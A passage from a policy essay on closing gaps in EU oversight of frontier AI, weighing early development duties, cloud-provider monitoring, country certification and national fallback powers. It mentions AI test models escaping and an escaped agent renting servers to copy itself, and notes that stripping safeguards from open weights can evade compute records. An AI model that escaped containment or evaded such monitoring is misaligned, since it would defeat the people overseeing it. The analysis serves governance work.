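The EU could close both gaps by starting companies' duties during development. Any company that sells a frontier model in the EU would then have to contain and monitor the models it is still testing, and report escapes, wherever its laboratory is. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may already cover some models that companies never release publicly, so an amendment would partly settle an existing dispute. In the October debate, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for liability to cover testing and development too. OpenAI's chief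 executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Several US senators want civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The Commission maintains that the current law is sufficient. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, repeated this at a summit in Dublin while scientific advisers were calling for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

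Early duties would also help with open weights, which nobody can recall once they are published. If the AI Office could require test results a few weeks before publication, it would have time to object, which none of the other remedies offers.

One objection is that the EU would be regulating research in California. EU competition law offers a precedent, since it can cover conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The AI Office would still need American cooperation to inspect the laboratory, and it would have little power over a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

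Early duties could also slow research, including safety research. How much they slow it depends on what the EU requires. Reporting an escape and keeping test machines off the open internet cost little compared with training a frontier model. Requiring approval for every training run would cost far more, and the AI Office's 38 safety staff could not handle many applications. A sensible amendment would start with containment and reporting, and require prior review only for releasing weights or for models above a high danger threshold.

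### Duties on cloud companies

A regulator in Brussels cannot see what happens in a foreign laboratory, but the company that owns the computers can see some of it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States make cloud companies check who their largest AI customers are, as banks must do. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, developed this into four roles for the companies that supply computing power:

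- protecting models and data from theft;
- keeping records of who uses how much computing power;
- verifying customers' identities and some of what they report about their models;
- cutting off customers who break the rules.

Cloud companies can help most in an emergency by cutting off access. They can suspend an account at any time, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip. Identity checks could also make it harder for an escaped AI agent to rent servers for copies of itself, a possibility that Egan and Heim mention.

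Cloud companies already have much of the necessary information because they bill customers for it. Heim and colleagues think these companies could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the work has used. The companies would need to see the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran.

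These limits matter for the modified open-weight model on a foreign server. Removing a model's safeguards or running it for a few criminals would take too little computing power to stand out in the records. To notice an attack on a hospital, the cloud company would have to monitor what customers do with the model, which is much more intrusive than counting chip-hours. Requests to finished models also far outnumber training runs, so the checks would have to be automatic.

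Ansari rated none of the 20 controls on running models adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, even where the technology exists. Controls on cloud companies don't reach people who run a downloaded model on their own machines. A purely European duty would not bind a foreign hosting company that sells nothing in the EU. Heim and colleagues warn that unless many governments adopt the scheme, it could create another form of arbitrage, in which AI work moves to countries with weaker oversight.

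Some leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that own them. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to computing power that a company supplies to itself, because a developer could otherwise avoid them by using its own data centres. But a company that checks itself gives regulators less assurance than an independent supplier would.

The main objection to monitoring by cloud companies is privacy. Hospitals, banks and governments keep confidential data in the cloud, and Europeans already worry about how much American providers can see. Monitoring of AI training can be defended well, because a high threshold would affect only a few customers and the monitoring would rely on billing data. That defense is weaker for everyday use, where useful monitoring might mean reading what people ask. Regulators could limit the intrusion by requiring identity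 checks for large customers and letting cloud companies examine content only when they have specific signs of an attack.

The United States began to move in this direction in 2023, when President Biden ordered rules requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in 2025.

### Certifying countries

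Neither early duties nor cloud records would let the EU inspect a laboratory in California. An American regulator could do so if it had the power and chose to use it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that would give countries a reason to build such regulators. A new international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

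Similar systems already exist in three industries:

| Industry | Who assesses countries | What can happen to a country that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states oversee air safety | The United States and others can ban its airlines |
| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization audits states against its standards | Ports can detain its ships or refuse them entry |
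| Finance | The Financial Action Task Force evaluates controls on money laundering | The task force can put it on a public "grey" or "black" list |

The finance model is especially relevant to the problem of companies seeking a lenient enforcer, because the task force examines both whether a country has rules and whether its authorities apply them effectively. A country with a strict law could not pass if its regulator did not enforce it.

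Some evidence suggests that such systems work. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with the finance task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they concede that money laundering itself is hard to measure. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but better aircraft must explain part of that improvement.

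The organisation could not punish anyone. It would depend on governments to restrict trade, but doing so hurts their own businesses, so each government would prefer to leave it to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore certify only countries that write the trade restrictions into national law in advance, so that enforcement would happen unless a government acted to stop it. The weakness of this design is that if one large market left, others could follow.

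Enforcement is also harder for AI than for aviation and shipping, partly because a model can be downloaded across a border, while a plane can be turned away at an airport. The United States matters most because it has the leading laboratories. If it did not take part, the EU would have to ban American models that its own companies and cybersecurity agency rely on, or exempt them and defeat the purpose. Europeans experienced some of the effects of such a ban when an American export order cut off their access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

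Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries could start and let others join later. This would be quicker and could establish common standards, but a group without the United States or China would not reach most frontier laboratories. They would also have each country's own regulator inspect companies, to try to address the fear that inspectors would leak secrets to rivals.

The political prospects are mixed. Uuk reported in October that the EU had backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Monitoring is a much smaller commitment than certification with trade restrictions, but the US still opposes international regulation. In November Uuk reported that the EU was considering a global deal after the US midterm elections. Governments could start by agreeing to report escapes to one another, which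 would require little of them and would show how much further they were willing to cooperate.

### A fallback right for host states

Only the Commission enforces the duties on models, so none of these remedies helps if it is slow or gives in to trade pressure.

The EU could give member states a temporary power to act, modelled on the GDPR's urgency procedure and on the AI Act's own procedure for products such as the Lisbon recruitment tool. It could work like this:

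1. Italy sends the AI Office evidence that a model poses a serious and imminent danger.
2. If the AI Office has not acted within three days, Italy may restrict the model on its own territory for up to three months.
3. The Commission must decide within a month whether to extend the restriction to the whole EU or lift it.

Aviation again offers a parallel. After a Russian airliner crashed in Egypt in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh airport on its own authority, although Britain and Egypt both belonged to the international aviation system. Other governments could then consider Britain's decision when making their own.

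A restriction in Italy would not stop an attacker in Portugal. The deadline for the Commission may be more useful than the national restriction, because it would force a decision that could protect everyone. The right would also do nothing about an escaped test model or copies of published weights. Many national authorities lack the experts to collect convincing evidence.

The 27 governments might issue conflicting orders, some for political reasons. A mistaken ban would be expensive for the bank in Milan and every other Italian business that had built products on Quillon's model. But the proposed right would not let states write their own safety rules, and the Commission could overrule a bad decision within weeks. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT suggests that even a short national restriction can make a company change its product. The larger risk is that the Commission would get used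 to waiting for a member state to act first.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Choosing a lenient member state | Training and testing abroad | Releasing or running models outside the EU | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability where the victim lives | Mostly closes it, because the victim's law normally applies | Does little about escaped test models | Helps if the maker, importer or representative can pay | Insurance and lawsuits |
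| Duties before release | Adds little, because the Commission already enforces | Closes the gap in the rules for companies that sell in the EU, but not the gap in inspections | Could stop dangerous weights before publication | Slower research and disputes with Washington |
| Duties on cloud companies | Adds little | Helps if the developer rents from a company under the duties | Helps with large hosts, but misses private computers and foreign hosts that don't sell in the EU | Loss of privacy |
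| Certification of countries | Could expose weak national enforcers | Closes most of it if the United States and China take part | Discourages safe havens, but cannot recall copies | Loss of access to uncertified countries' AI |
| Fallback right for host states | Provides a second enforcer if the Commission fails to act | Does little | Can restrict a service in one country, but not attacks from elsewhere | Conflicting orders and mistaken bans |
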